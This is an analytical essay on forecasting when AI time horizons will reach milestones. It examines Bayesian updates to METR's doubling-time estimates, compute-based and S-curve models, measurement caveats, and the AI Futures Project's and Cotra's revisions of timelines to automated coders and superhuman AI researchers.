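Suppose developers release four leading models a year, and each measured horizon scatters independently around the trend with a standard deviation of 0.3 in natural log units, or roughly a third. The prior on g has a standard deviation of 0.5. The forecaster gives equal probability to exponential growth and to a curve whose growth rate rises by 0.3 every year. Suppose also that the accelerating curve is correct. Each curve can take whatever starting level and average slope fit best.

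| Years of data | Weight on the data for the rate | Typical odds for the correct shape | Its probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 1.0 to 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 88% | 1.1 to 1 | 52% |
| 3 | 96% | 1.9 to 1 | 66% |
| 4 | 98% | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| 5 | 99% | about 5,300 to 1 | over 99.9% |

After three years of data, the prior on the growth rate hardly matters, but the probabilities assigned to the trend shapes have まだ changed little from their prior values. The two fitted curves never differ by more than about 0.2 over those three years, which is less than the noise in a single measurement. The gap between them grows with the square of the record's length, and the evidence depends on the gap squared and on the number of models. The logarithm of the odds therefore grows with roughly the fifth power of the record's length, so the data barely distinguish the shapes for years and then do so quickly.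 If shocks are permanent, the logarithm of the odds grows only with the cube of the record's length.

The forecasts diverge well before the data can show which curve fits better. For a three-year record with an average growth rate of 1.93 per year, METR's figure since 2023, the exponential reaches a thousand times its present level in 3.6 years. Uncertainty about the growth rate widens that only to a range of 3.2 to 4.0 years. The accelerating curve takes 2.4 years. A curve that slows by as much as the other accelerates stops rising at about 31 times the present level, so it never reaches a thousand.

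If the forecaster began with equal belief in all three shapes and the data fell exactly on the exponential, the slowing curve would still have a probability of about 26%. An interval based only on the uncertainty in g leaves out this uncertainty about the shape, so it is better to give the probability of each shape and the date that shape implies.

A bend in the trend raises the same problem. Someone might take the 196-day doubling time as a prior and the 131-day figure as new data. On a log scale, with the old suite's interval for the prior, the formula gives 168 days. The 95% interval, 148 to 191 days, excludes both inputs. This calculation counts every model since 2023 twice and treats a possible change of pace as measurement error. A better approach is to assign some probability to a bend and estimate the current rate from the models after it, although this leaves a shorter record.

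A time horizon has to double about 5.6 times to grow from a working week (40 hours) to a working year (2,000 hours). That takes 3.0 years if each doubling takes 196 days, 2.0 years at 131 days and 1.7 years at 110 days.

### Growth tied to compute

All of Moss's curves make ability depend on the calendar. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker make it depend on compute in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They assume that a model's horizon depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. They also assume that compute spent on experiments is the only input that drives algorithmic progress, and that new ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve. In the long run, algorithmic efficiency then grows at a fixed multiple, r, of the growth rate of experimental compute. If training and experimental compute grow together,

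growth rate of horizon = e × (1 + r) × growth rate of compute

where e is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and algorithms stay the same. The paper estimates e at about 0.45 and takes r to be about 0.95, so the horizon's growth rate is roughly 0.89 times that of compute.

To test whether e is constant, the researchers compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in each family were trained in nearly the same way. The researchers inferred most of the time horizons from benchmark scores. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within families, or 95% after they corrected for how efficiently developers divided compute between model size and data. The largest models gained slightly less than the line predicted. The researchers call the evidence consistent with the theory but not decisive.

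The forecast takes future compute from OpenAI's own spending projections, under which growth slows from about 2028. A 50% horizon of one month then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and an 80% horizon of one month arrives seven years later than under simple extrapolation. The delay is longer for the 80% horizon because it is further behind. The delays grow if returns to compute diminish, as there are hints of in the largest models. For example, a 50% horizon of one week would then be delayed by seven years instead of two.

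Between 2019 and 2025, time horizons and compute both grew at roughly constant rates, so a trend in time and a trend in compute fit METR's data equally well. Testing more models won't show which trend is right until compute growth speeds up or slows down. Until then, whether a forecaster predicts 2029 or 2033 depends on what they believe causes the trend.

Evidence from outside the series can still help test the assumptions. If horizon growth is proportional to compute growth, a drop in doubling time from 196 days to 131 means that compute must also have grown about 50% faster on a log scale. Estimates of training compute show no such acceleration, but the theory concerns all research compute, for which the data are poorer.

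The assumption that labour, whether human or AI, doesn't limit progress looks weaker than it did in 2025. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) relays METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would not be surprising, and that perhaps 80% of the speed-up is due to AI. If so, compute growth could slow without a proportional slowdown in the growth of time horizons. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

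The paper relaxes its assumption for human researchers. If their number grows at OpenAI's recent pace, halving compute growth would reduce horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. That calculation does not include AI systems that do research.

### Growth that levels off

Ge, Bastani and Bastani argue in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) that the data support a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted an S-curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025, and found that its inflection point, where growth begins to slow, was June 6, 2025.

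Ge and colleagues report a mean squared error of 27 for their S-curve and 340 for METR's exponential. But they fitted the S-curve to minimise this same error, measured in the horizon itself, whereas METR minimises error in the horizon's logarithm. On Ge and colleagues' measure, missing a 173-minute horizon by 10% counts about a thousand times as much as missing a 5.4-minute horizon by 10%, so the comparison depends mostly on the few newest models. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair.

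They also offer a reason to expect a plateau. In a second model, the horizon is the product of a base language model's ability and a boost from reasoning, the step-by-step working that developers have trained into models since late 2024. Each factor follows its own S-curve. They prove that a product of staggered S-curves can grow roughly exponentially until the last one flattens. On this view, the trend continues only if developers keep finding new techniques as important as reasoning. They put the inflection point in November 2024 for base models and in June 2026 for reasoning. The projections stay close to METR's until about July 2026.

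METR rejects S-curves because it has seen no slowdown. When the data cover only the early part of an S-curve, small changes in the data can lead to very different estimates of its ceiling.

Later measurements are strong evidence against the simple S-curve. Such a curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, so the old suite's horizons of 94 minutes for o3 in April 2025 and 138 minutes for GPT-5 in August put the ceiling at roughly three to five hours. The new suite's estimates for the same models put it at four to seven hours. Opus 4.6 probably exceeded the higher range within months, although the lower end of its interval, 5.3 hours, falls inside that range. A horizon of a working week is far above either range.

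There has been less time to test the two-part model. Under this model, reasoning can raise the horizon by at most one more doubling after June 2026. If the trend had continued at 3.6 months per doubling, the horizon would have doubled about one and a half times by late November. That difference is too small to distinguish the model from the trend, given the noise in each measurement. The level of the horizon is a problem for this model too. In January 2026, Cotra calculated that the long-run trend implied somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year, and gave a median forecast of 24 hours. A working week is about 40 hours, although a new set of tasks makes the comparison imprecise.

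None of this shows that growth is accelerating. The latest doubling time, about 110 days, is within METR's earlier interval of 107 to 161 days. Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures of AI capability, but those measures focus on programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers and developers can train models on the results. Epoch AI detected no acceleration on another benchmark, WeirdML V2, but it had only about a year of earlier data and might have missed a change. The right curve may therefore depend on the kind of work.

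### Where the horizon is a poor measure of progress

All these arguments rely on the measured horizons. METR assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 models by allowing the line to bend. They found it nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, but close to straight elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

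This changes the likelihood, because a small error in a model's estimated ability becomes a large error in its horizon wherever difficulty is flat:

standard error of ln(horizon) = standard error of ability / slope of the difficulty curve

If difficulty rises with task length only a fifth as fast in the flat stretch as elsewhere, a horizon estimate there has five times the standard error and should get one twenty-fifth of the weight when fitting the trend. The second stage of METR's method does not make this adjustment.

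GPT-4-era models are the most affected, and they anchor the early end of the trend since 2023. The time horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for the first GPT-4 to 214 minutes for GPT-5, which is 5.9 doublings in 877 days, or one every 148 days. If the first GPT-4's horizon had been 10 minutes, the doubling time would be 198 days, and a model in the flat stretch would need hardly any more ability to make up that difference. A likelihood that allowed for the flat stretch would be wider, so a prior on g would have more influence on the estimate.

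Repeated attempts at the same task also add less information than independent attempts would. METR runs each model on each task several times. If the attempts were independent, a model would pass all or fail all of its attempts at a task about 60% of the time, but this happens 83% of the time. A formula that counts every attempt separately therefore overstates the precision of the data, as it does with near-identical graphics processors.

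Nguyen and Fithian's version predicted held-out results better than the standard one on all 12 of their measures, and the improvement came mostly from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. They do not dispute the exponential growth. When they rescaled the models' estimated abilities and plotted them directly, the points nearly matched METR's horizons (R² = 0.996). METR's chart may therefore track ability well even where its units, minutes of human work, are misleading.

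A forecast date for a one-month time horizon depends on a prior for how task difficulty rises with task length, as well as a prior for the trend in ability. METR's January suite has no tasks longer than about 30 hours, and difficulty may not keep rising at the same rate beyond that. Even if ability grows as before, horizons will jump from a week to a month if difficulty is flat over that range, and will appear to stall if it rises steeply.

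Errors in the human times seem to matter less for the rate. When *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) included the uncertainty in those times, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The level was less stable, since a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3. At 131 days per doubling, that would shift a forecast date by about five months. The rate could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, because the recorded times for those tasks would then be too short. The public data cannot rule this out.

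Other choices affect the newest models' estimates most, so they also change the trend's slope and curvature. In a note for METR, Barry finds that reasonable alternatives to the success curve lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. Dropping the publicly available tasks reduces the horizon of Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to just over 7.

For ordinary work, the gap in level may be much larger. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with figures from inside OpenAI and Google, and finds the extrapolations 33 and 41 times too long. If that ratio stayed constant, a factor of 33 would delay a milestone by about five doublings, or 1.8 years at 131 days each. Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations imply. If growth is slower, the delay lengthens with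 every doubling, and a forecaster of real research work needs a separate prior for how fast horizons on that work grow.

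## AI Futures Project forecasts: how a revised doubling time moves a date

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the AI 2027 scenario, bases its forecasts partly on METR's time horizons and publishes the doubling time it assumes. Two of its forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, revised that assumption early in 2026 and explained why, so outsiders can compare the revision with what Bayes' rule would have given. Neither of them computed a formal posterior; they chose their medians by judgement. (The readings of their revisions as updates, and all waiting times and dates not credited to a source, are illustrations.)

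### From a doubling time to an automated coder

The project's main milestone for coding is the "automated coder", an AI system that a leading AI company would find so useful that it would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), posted in December, explains how the group's model forecasts when this system will arrive. The forecaster chooses the present doubling time and the time horizon that an automated coder would need. The model converts the trend over time into a trend over effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. It extends this trend to find how much effective compute the required horizon would take, then simulates compute, human labour and AI's contribution to research to estimate when a company will have that much.

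Another input sets how much shorter or longer each doubling is than the last. The forecasters prefer an accelerating curve because they expect AI eventually to outperform people at tasks of any length, a point an exponential never reaches. This choice matters at least as much as the doubling time. In December, Kokotajlo reported that switching to an exponential, with the other inputs unchanged, would delay the automated coder by five years, to 2034. With a doubling time of about four months, even the exponential gave 2030.

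That four-year difference is larger than the simple formula implies. Cutting the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 shortens a wait by 27%, or only 2.3 years out of 8.5. The model probably amplifies the change because it projects slower growth in compute and labour in later years, so progress towards a delayed milestone also slows.

Changes to the model itself have moved the date further. With Lifland's median inputs, the group's earlier model gave January 2027 as the arrival date for a superhuman coder, and the December model gave December 2031. Revised inputs accounted for about one year of this five-year shift. The largest part, about two years, came from a smaller estimate of how much AI would speed up research before that milestone.

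The forecasters further adjusted their published medians by judgement. Lifland moved the model's date for the automated coder from late 2030 to mid 2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and possible shortages of data. Kokotajlo added one year.

### The revision of early 2026

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened both doubling times and brought both dates forward by about a year and a half.

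| | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time before | 5.5 months | 5.5 months |
| Doubling time after | 4 months | 4.5 months |
| Automated coder before | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| Automated coder after | mid 2028 | mid 2030 |

Other inputs changed along with the doubling time. The group switched to METR's new task suite and added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon required for an automated coder from three years of work to one, because Opus 4.6 impressed him. Smaller changes affected the estimate of how much AI already speeds up coding and Kokotajlo's assumptions about progress after the milestone.

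The update does not divide the shift among these changes, but a rough estimate is possible. If the wait from January 2026 shrinks in proportion to the doubling time, Kokotajlo's date becomes about 12 months earlier and Lifland's about 13. Kokotajlo's lower requirement removes 1.6 doublings of four months each, which takes off about another six months. By this estimate, the doubling time accounts for perhaps two thirds to three quarters of each shift, though its share could be larger if the model amplifies the change as it did in Kokotajlo's December comparison.

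### Reading the revision as an update

METR (2026) had fitted a doubling time of 131 days, or 4.3 months, to models released since 2023. Lifland's move from 5.5 months to 4.5 covers about four fifths of the distance to that fit on a log scale. METR's interval implies a standard error of about 0.10 on that scale, so a conjugate update would move as far as Lifland did if the prior were centered on 5.5 months with a standard deviation of 0.21. Such a prior has a 95% range of 3.6 to 8.3 months. It carries as much information as about seven months of data if shocks are permanent, or about 20 months if noise is independent, while the actual record covers nearly three years.

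Kokotajlo's 4-month doubling time is shorter than the doubling time fitted to data since 2023. A conjugate update starting from 5.5 months could not produce it, because the result would fall between 5.5 months and the fitted value. Kokotajlo must have used evidence that the fit leaves out or gives little weight.

The forecasters were probably responding to the faster trend that began in 2024, which new models were continuing, according to the update. METR's fit to data since 2024 gives a doubling time of 89 days, or 2.9 months. Kokotajlo moved his estimate half the way to that figure and Lifland moved his about a third, and a conjugate update could produce either result. Whether Kokotajlo overshot the data or was cautious therefore depends on which years are included in the fit.

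Other analysts' doubling times vary in the same way. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, gives about 135 days for 2025, 185 for 2024 and 210 for the longer record. The essay *METR Time Horizons*, on METR's new suite, gives about four months for 2024 and 2025 together and three months for 2025 alone.

The essay also gives a reason not to trust the shorter record fully. From 2024, companies rapidly expanded reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. They can't keep expanding it so quickly once it makes up a large share of training compute, so the essay predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. Kokotajlo had made the same argument in December. The slowdown has not appeared so far. METR's November figure for the doubling time was 3.6 months, shorter than both revised medians, although it comes from a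 different set of tasks.

Treating 5.5 months as a prior is also a problem, because it almost exactly matches the old suite's fit for models since 2023, and the new fit covers mostly the same models. Much of the revision may therefore reflect a corrected measurement, in which case the new fit should replace the old one.

Evidence from outside METR's series also influenced the dates. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared events with the authors' earlier scenario and found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. In their first-quarter update, the forecasters calculated that the automated coder would arrive in 2028 if this pace continued. The estimate depends on how the predictions are averaged, and counting each one equally gave a mean of 75%. In July, after more data came in, the forecasters raised their preliminary estimate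 to 75%.

Evidence about the present level of ability can also change a forecaster's view of the rate. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the time horizon on easily checked software tasks at about 20 times the horizon on METR's suite, while its author had expected a factor of four. The author also came to expect faster progress during the year. A constant factor of 20 would not by itself justify expecting faster progress, because it changes the level of the trend but not its growth rate.

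### How much the prior still matters

Suppose two forecasters start from Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in late November 2025 with a 50% time horizon of about five hours. They want to predict when the horizon will reach 2,000 hours, a working year, which is 8.64 doublings away. One has a prior for the doubling time centred on seven months, close to the long-run trend, and the other has a prior centred on four months. Both update on METR's estimate of 4.3 months, which has a standard error of 0.10 on the log scale.

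| Basis of the forecast | Prior centred on 7 months | Prior centred on 4 months | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior alone | December 2030 | October 2028 | 26 months |
| Updated, prior standard deviation 0.2 | April 2029 | December 2028 | 4 months |
| Updated, prior standard deviation 0.1 | November 2029 | November 2028 | 12 months |

With the wider priors, the data get 80% of the weight, and the doubling times become 4.7 and 4.2 months. With the narrower priors, the data get half the weight, and the doubling times become 5.5 and 4.1 months. To shrink the gap from 12 months to four, the forecasters with narrow priors would need a record four times as precise, which would take about 11 years of data in total if shocks are permanent, or a little over four years if noise is independent.

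An accelerating curve makes all these dates earlier. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the same 8.64 doublings take as long as six at the initial pace. The two forecasters' dates, before any update, would then be 18 months apart instead of 26.

A reader asked the AI Futures Project whether another year of data should narrow its forecast of when the automated coder will arrive. One of its forecasters replied that the uncertainty should fall on average but could easily rise, especially if the milestone looks further away by then. The date can become less certain even as the growth rate becomes better known, because an error in the doubling time moves a distant date more than a near one, and because the group expects compute and labour to grow more slowly in later years.

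### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

Ajeya Cotra's January 2026 forecast shows how a long-run growth rate can lower an estimate. At the time, the longest measured horizon was Opus 4.5's five hours. Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a median of 24 hours by the end of the year. The long-run trend implied just under 20 hours, and she went a little higher in case the recent trend was faster. Her 20th percentile was about 15 hours and her 80th about 40.

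Going from 5 hours to 24 in 13 months requires a doubling time of about 5.8 months. On a log scale, that gives METR's 4.3-month trend roughly 30% of the weight and the long-run trend the rest. If Cotra had relied entirely on the 4.3-month trend, the median would have been about 42 hours, slightly above the forecast's 80th percentile.

METR then estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Cotra wrote in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence in March that the January forecast was much too conservative, and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. To reach that length, the horizon would have to double every three months.

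The 12-hour estimate alone would not justify such a large revision. The January forecast implied a horizon of about 6.7 hours by then, and METR's interval for Opus 4.6 was so wide that, on a log scale, the estimate was less than one standard error above the forecast. Cotra declined to take the figure literally and also relied on other evidence. Opus 4.6 had at least sometimes solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. Agents had also built a browser and a C compiler, well-specified projects that would take a person weeks or months.

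Cotra also gave a theoretical reason for faster growth. People can split a month-long project into smaller pieces much more easily than a one-hour task. If AI agents can reliably do 80-hour tasks, teams of them might manage much larger projects, and measured horizons would then rise faster than exponentially. Cotra doubted that this would work fully, since splitting up a six-month project might itself take two months.

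By November, leading models had reached a working-week horizon, which is at the 80th percentile of the January forecast and less than half of the March guess. Although METR had changed its tasks by then, this suggests that the long-run rate made the January forecast too low, and that the March guess may have been too high.

### August: coding speed and revenue

A commenter on the December model had already questioned its reliance on time horizons, arguing that a horizon of several years is hard to define because long projects involve feedback and many interacting details. The commenter also thought that even a 3-year requirement, let alone 125 years, was far more than was needed to automate most coding. One of the modellers replied that the model used the horizon only to set the effective compute needed for an automated coder, that other measures could be used for this, and that the group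 would have included some if it had had more time. Kokotajlo agreed that 125 years was excessive and had chosen a lower value partly for that reason. Another participant defended long horizons as a way to allow for tacit knowledge, the unwritten knowledge that experienced staff rely on.

Raising the requirement from one year to 125 years adds seven doublings, which moves the date back by 28 months if each doubling takes four months.

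In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added forecasts based on AI companies' revenue and on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Each forecaster then weighted the forecasts from uplift, revenue and time horizons. The group gave uplift the most weight because it is easier to judge how much uplift an automated coder would provide than how long its time horizon would be.

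In its simplest form, the uplift method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially, so that no speed-up counts as zero. Kokotajlo's medians were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder:

log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) × 5 months = 21 months

That gives a date around May 2028. Staff surveys at Anthropic suggested a doubling time of about 3.5 months, which would give November 2027. Kokotajlo chose five months partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought uplift was growing more slowly, so their opinions in effect acted as a prior.

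The result also depends on the present level of uplift, which is hard to measure. Kokotajlo treated an uplift of 1.04 as a rough lower limit, based on a METR study that probably underestimated the effect. Starting from 1.04 would add 4.6 doublings and delay the automated coder by almost two years.

Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave nearly the same date and became slightly more confident. The agreement deserves some caution because the same person chose the inputs to all three methods, and the update admits that the forecasters may have unconsciously picked values that confirmed their existing views. Lifland had also seen results from the simple uplift model before choosing its inputs.

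### November: a measured speed-up

The November update relied mainly on a different kind of evidence. METR had estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

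The forecasters then ran the model with its existing distributions of inputs and kept only the simulated histories that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up. This is a Bayesian update by simulation, in which the original runs represent the prior and the runs they kept represent the posterior. The median date for a superhuman AI researcher, which could replace a company's best human researchers, became February 2027. The date was later if the runs also had to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, because runs that matched both usually had slower growth in AI's abilities.

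Simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid 2027 to mid 2028. They used researchers' reported productivity, the share of research tasks that AI had automated, and estimates of AI's research judgement. None of the main methods in the November summary extrapolated the time horizon directly. All the forecasters concluded that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. These dates are for a later milestone than the automated coder, so they are not directly comparable with the ones from early 2026.

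The filter treats the 1.7-fold speed-up as known, although METR's estimate was quite uncertain. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimated overall acceleration ranges from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and falls to 1.4-fold when other companies' models are included. If AI caused 80% (on a log scale) of a 1.4-fold acceleration, its contribution would be 1.3-fold.

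A better method would keep every simulated history and weight it by how well it fits METR's evidence. For example, suppose the prior for AI's contribution had a median of 1.25-fold and a 4% chance of 1.7-fold or more. Suppose also that the 1.7-fold estimate has the same percentage uncertainty as METR's overall range of 1.3-fold to 3-fold, treated as a 90% interval. The conjugate formula on a log scale then gives a contribution of about 1.4-fold.

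However, this calculation assumes the prior is sound, and such a surprising result gave the forecasters good reason to doubt theirs. They listed several possible faults in the model but reached no firm conclusion. With a heavier-tailed prior, the estimate would move further towards 1.7-fold.

### Objections to the November forecast

Karthik Tadepalli, whose pooled estimate of algorithmic efficiency appeared earlier, largely accepted METR's findings at first but later thought people were updating too quickly. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the main cause but did not rule out compute for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute for experiments. In a model by Greenblatt, experimental compute at twice its trend level would speed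 up progress 1.24-fold without any extra help from AI. Dividing METR's twofold estimate by 1.24 leaves 1.6-fold, and dividing the 1.4-fold estimate by the same factor leaves only 1.13-fold.

The other main disagreement is about how much AI speeds up individual researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates this from METR's twofold figure. Because software is only one source of progress, software would have to improve about two to three times as fast. If labour and experimental compute contribute equally to software progress, labour would have to speed up by the square of that factor, about four to nine times. The figure rises to perhaps ten if ideas are becoming harder to find, which is close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic staff reported in informal polls.

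Tadepalli considers such reports implausible. Under the same kind of model, even a sevenfold speed-up implies that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep using current models instead of the older GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a labour speed-up of about 1.3-fold and an overall acceleration of 1.10-fold to 1.12-fold, though the true effect was probably somewhat larger. The survey covers a different company and compares current models with an older model rather than with no AI, so it doesn't establish how much AI helps Anthropic.

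Tadepalli also objects to the last step of the forecast, from automated AI research to AI that outperforms experts at almost everything. That step may require data from other fields that faster AI research cannot supply. METR's report has no evidence on this point, so it should not change the view of someone who already expected such a bottleneck.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the November update but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Mowshowitz thinks some people are overreacting and that much of the revision corrects an earlier failure to believe what Anthropic and OpenAI had reported about their own progress. METR's assessment was partly old evidence for forecasters who had already taken those reports into account, so it should have moved their dates less.
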